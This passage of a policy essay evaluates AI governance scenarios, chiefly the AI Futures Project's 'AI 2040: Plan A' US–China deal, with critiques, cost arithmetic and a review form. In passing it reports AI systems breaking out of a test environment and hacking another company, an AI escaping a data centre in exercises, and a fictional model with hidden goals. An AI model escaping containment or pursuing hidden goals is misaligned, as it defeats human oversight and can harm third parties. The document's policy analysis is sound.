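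Language models drafted most of the report that contains this advice, so RAND's name on the cover is a weaker guarantee than usual, though that doesn't make the advice wrong. The trigger about AI research needs work because "half" could refer to hours, tasks or results, and only the AI companies can measure it. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to share such figures.

They are also cautious about "trip wires" that would trigger a policy automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They would therefore use indicators to organise ongoing assessment, without committing anyone to a response.

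This leaves a trigger easy to ignore. A government could instead commit to requiring the minister, within 30 days, either to start the next stage or to publish the reason for not doing so. It also needs to prepare that stage in advance. Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislation and administration, so a government that waits for mass redundancies before designing them will be too late.

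A trigger that comes too late can be worse than no trigger. If the health ministry got its warning before only 20 per cent of attack waves, the £30 million first step would never be the cheapest choice. Doing nothing would be cheapest if the chance of attacks were below 20 per cent, and replacing the software immediately would be cheapest if it were higher.

### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project proposes using stories to test policies, a method it calls scenario scrutiny. Under this method, anyone who recommends a policy should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. They should keep asking what happens next, and whether each government and company is acting in its own interests. If they can't write such a story, the policy probably has a serious fault.

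Retraining is one possible policy for people who lose office jobs to AI. In a scenario where AI can do all office work, they retrain for manual jobs or for work that customers want a person to do. The writer then has to say how many such jobs exist and how long it takes AI to produce robots that can do the manual ones. Another possible policy is to try to beat China to AGI. If America wins by a year, the writer has to say what America does in that year to stop China catching up, because the aim of winning the race doesn't specify this.

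The test can unfairly reject a policy if the scenario is about a danger the policy wasn't meant to address. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's committee must choose in October 2027 between continuing to use Agent-4, an AI it distrusts, and losing its lead. Making AI companies liable for harm would not help with that choice, but it might prevent much ordinary misuse in a world where courts still work. The AI Futures Project accepts this, and suggests that people ask how much they had to change the future they expect before the policy mattered.

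A policy's success in a scenario proves less than its failure would. The project compares a scenario to the blueprint in a bid for a building contract, which is reasonable to require but isn't enough to justify awarding the contract. A good writer can make many bad policies work on paper, and the project concedes that writing the story can make its author overconfident. It would be safer to have an opponent write a second story in which the same policy fails. One reader also objected that leaders don't reliably follow their country's interests, so a story in which they all do may be less realistic than it looks.

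### Plan A's story

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the AI Futures Project's own attempt to meet this standard. It has six authors, including Kokotajlo and Larsen, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The project says that in this story superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not stepped in.

In 2029 the two governments make a deal. Inspectors from both countries find nearly all of the world's AI chips, about 98.5 per cent according to Astral Codex Ten, and AI development continues only in data centres that both sides can monitor. The governments jointly raise the level of capability they permit. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches the best human experts, and use vast numbers of these systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, and everyone lives well on a citizens' dividend.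 In 2040 AI takes over some functions of government, including control of nuclear weapons.

The plan allows about a decade because the authors expect the deal to weaken. Arms control treaties lapse, and chips and algorithms improve until a dangerous system no longer needs a large data centre. Either country could then be training one on the 1.5 per cent of chips that nobody found. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since signing. The authors suggest putting the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, so that destroying them need not start a war.

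Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's individual authors give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. They also estimate a roughly 48 per cent chance that such an agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. 80,000 Hours' summary of a July interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, gives a higher range of 5 to 20 per cent, possibly because it covers Plan A "or something like it". The summary also gives about a 15 per cent chance that everything ends in catastrophe even under the plan.

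On Friedman's figures, the chance that the deal happens and stays healthy for ten years is about 2 to 8 per cent (0.03 × 0.52 to 0.15 × 0.52). A chance that low would badly undermine the scenario as a forecast, but its value as a recommendation depends more on how much a government's efforts could raise the chance, and how useful those efforts would be if the deal never happened.

### The case against Plan A

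Friedman's main objection is that the plan assumes the political will it needs. In the story, an alarmed president quickly brings AI companies and data centres under control, whereas a real president would have to contend with Congress, the courts, the states and private owners. The story also has China become open enough for foreign auditors to trust what they see. He argues that the concessions most likely to attract Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington.

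The defence is that America is wise "by narrative fiat", as Astral Codex Ten puts it. This is fair for the first decision, since any recommendation has to imagine that somebody follows it. But it doesn't cover the following decade, when America holds at least two presidential elections and has to keep choosing well. One of the team's own tabletop exercises ended badly when a new administration took office and dropped the restrictions.

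Kokotajlo also told 80,000 Hours that nobody knows what will be politically possible after a few more years of AI progress, and that governments have reversed themselves before. In his exercises, leaders often reverse course after an incident such as an AI escaping from a data centre, though usually too late. He has changed one important detail since publication, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same, which he considers more plausible and a better strategy.

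About ten of the team's roughly 100 exercises began with Plan A, and Kokotajlo says these went much better on average. But the organisers told the players at the start that both governments had agreed in principle, so these exercises are some evidence about how the deal might work and almost none about whether the governments would sign it.

Other critics accuse the plan of selective optimism because it is realistic about companies but hopeful about governments. The best example comes from a LessWrong essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company finds a way in 2031 for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents shout, bargain and threaten until China gives in. The essay objects that there is no real procedure for settling the dispute, even though each country could by then wreck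 much of the other's economy. The group of governments that runs the deal still makes wise decisions in the scenario, and nothing in the group's design explains why.

An author replied that critics are welcome to propose a better procedure, and that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present race. The essay's writer answered that the looseness would put governments off signing. Radar can detect missiles in the air, but only a panel of experts who disagree with each other could judge whether a dangerous AI was close, so either side might use the power to destroy data centres for some unrelated reason. This seems right, but governments don't have to choose between Plan A and an unrestrained race. Friedman suggests starting with crisis hotlines, inspections of a few civilian data centres, and shared tests for specific dangers.

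The essay also argues that China probably wouldn't feel desperate enough to sign, since it is perhaps eight months behind in AI and ahead in batteries, robots and electricity. The author replied that if China caught up, the United States would want a deal more. That is true, but a deal requires both countries to want one at the same time.

Plan A should distinguish more clearly between what it recommends and what it predicts. Kokotajlo says that everything in it except the main recommendations is a prediction of what would follow, but he admits that there are many grey areas and that the team could have been clearer. For example, the story gives foreigners a smaller dividend than Americans because he expects that to happen, although he would prefer equal shares in the long run.

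Semafor reports a different objection from people who want faster AI development. They dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. The case for Plan A doesn't depend on the danger being inevitable, just as the health ministry doesn't need to be certain of attacks. But someone who puts the danger at one in a thousand can reasonably think the deal sacrifices too much.

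### Reflexivity

A published scenario can change the events it describes, an effect called reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The chip industry adopted it as a timetable, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep to the timetable.

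A scenario can also prompt people to prevent what it predicts. If *AI 2027* persuades AI companies to test their systems for hidden goals, and the tests catch a system like the story's Agent-4, the forecast will look wrong because people acted on it. Programmers faced this problem after January 2000, when few of the computer failures they had spent years working to prevent occurred. An author can make such a forecast easier to judge by stating its condition, for instance "a 20 per cent chance if no law requires such tests", and by naming earlier events that the warning is unlikely to prevent.

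The same scenario can also intensify the race it warns about. A reader of *AI 2027* may conclude that AI companies should slow down, or that America must stay more than two months ahead of China. Plan A carries the same risk because it advises the US government to treat China as a rival that will cheat if it can. Investors react even faster, as they may have done to the Citrini memo. A ministry can still publish a scenario, but it should first ask how a company, an investor and a rival government would respond.

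### Thirty years of cyber-catastrophe scenarios

Some scenarios may be published for their effect on readers. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) discusses a report that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" an AI catastrophe and hurrying to brief members of Congress. According to the report, the companies expected the catastrophe within 6 to 12 months, most likely as a cyberattack on banking, the internet, power or water.

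Lawson sees a precedent for AI scenarios in cyberwar exercises. RAND ran "day after" exercises on cyberwar in the 1990s, including a 1996 study in which Iran launched devastating attacks on the United States and its own neighbours. Eligible Receiver, Cyber ShockWave and American Blackout followed, ranging from secret exercises to television programmes. In each, he argues, the catastrophe is inevitable, the public panics, and Washington acts only afterwards, unless the story frightens it into acting first. News reports then treat the exercise as evidence of the threat. When the United States went to war with Iran, he notes, cyberattacks were the least effective part of Iran's response up to October 2026.

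That record is strong evidence against confident short-term warnings. If a national catastrophe had a 10 per cent chance each year, the chance of thirty years without one would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would be 74 per cent, so the quiet years are only weak evidence against a risk of that size. Over ten years, a 1 per cent annual risk adds up to nearly 10 per cent. In the hospital example, that would justify the £30 million first step but not the full programme.

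Some of the exercises also did good. In the 1997 exercise Eligible Receiver, government hackers broke into Pentagon networks, and the military set up a joint cyber-defence force the following year. Lawson himself thinks contingency planning is important. Cyberattacks also did harm during those thirty years, including about $10 billion of damage from NotPetya in 2017, by the American government's estimate.

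The past may also be a poor guide if attackers have changed. In July 2026, OpenAI's systems broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo says this was worse than anything he had expected AI to do by then. The attack didn't cut off anyone's power or water, so it falls well short of the catastrophe in the companies' exercises, but it was real and no human ordered it. The companies' interest in what Congress believes is a reason to ask for evidence from someone else, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

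### A review form

The form below lists the tests in order, and someone who did not write the proposal should fill it in. A failure in the first row should stop the review until the authors explain what they are claiming. A later failure may only mean that officials should ignore one part of the document.

In the example, which is a small part of Plan A, the United States spends $5 billion now on devices that can verify what a data centre is doing. Kokotajlo puts the cost of the first hardware in the single-digit billions. He also says that a deal could start without it if inspectors checked that the chips were switched off, but the data centres would then stand idle for perhaps 6 to 18 months. If that idle time would cost $200 billion, the devices are worth buying as long as the chance of a deal is above 5 ÷ 200, or 2.5 per cent.

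| Test | What a failure looks like | Verification devices |
|---|---|---|
| What does it claim? | Nobody can tell whether it is a forecast or a proposal | Pass. It is a proposal, though parts of the surrounding story are unclear |
| Did the story change your estimate? | The estimate rose and you can't name the reason | Write down the chance of any US–China deal to limit AI before reading |
| What must be true? | A load-bearing assumption has no argument behind it | Doubtful. Dangerous AI must still need large data centres, and the devices must be hard to fool |
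| Who has to adopt it? | Social effects follow automatically from a capability | Pass. A few owners of large data centres, under government orders |
| Does the mechanism work? | The conclusion needs a number that nobody has estimated | Partly. Someone should estimate the cost of idle data centres properly |
| What sets the date? | One guessed input moves it by years | Pass, unless AI research becomes fully automated before the devices are ready |
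| What would count against it? | No event before the next review could | Set a test: by the end of 2027, outside experts fail to fool a prototype |
| Does it help in other futures? | It works only in its author's story | Pass. Narrower agreements could use the devices too |
| Is it worth the cost? | It pays only at odds that its own supporters reject | Pass on the authors' 3 to 15 per cent, fail for a sceptic at 1 per cent |
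| How will others react? | Announcing it makes the harm more likely | Unclear. It could encourage talks, or give governments a new tool for surveillance |

The doubtful row and the sceptic's 1 per cent are both reasons to spend less at first. A government could spend $200 million on competing prototypes and a team to attack them, then decide on the rest after seeing the results.
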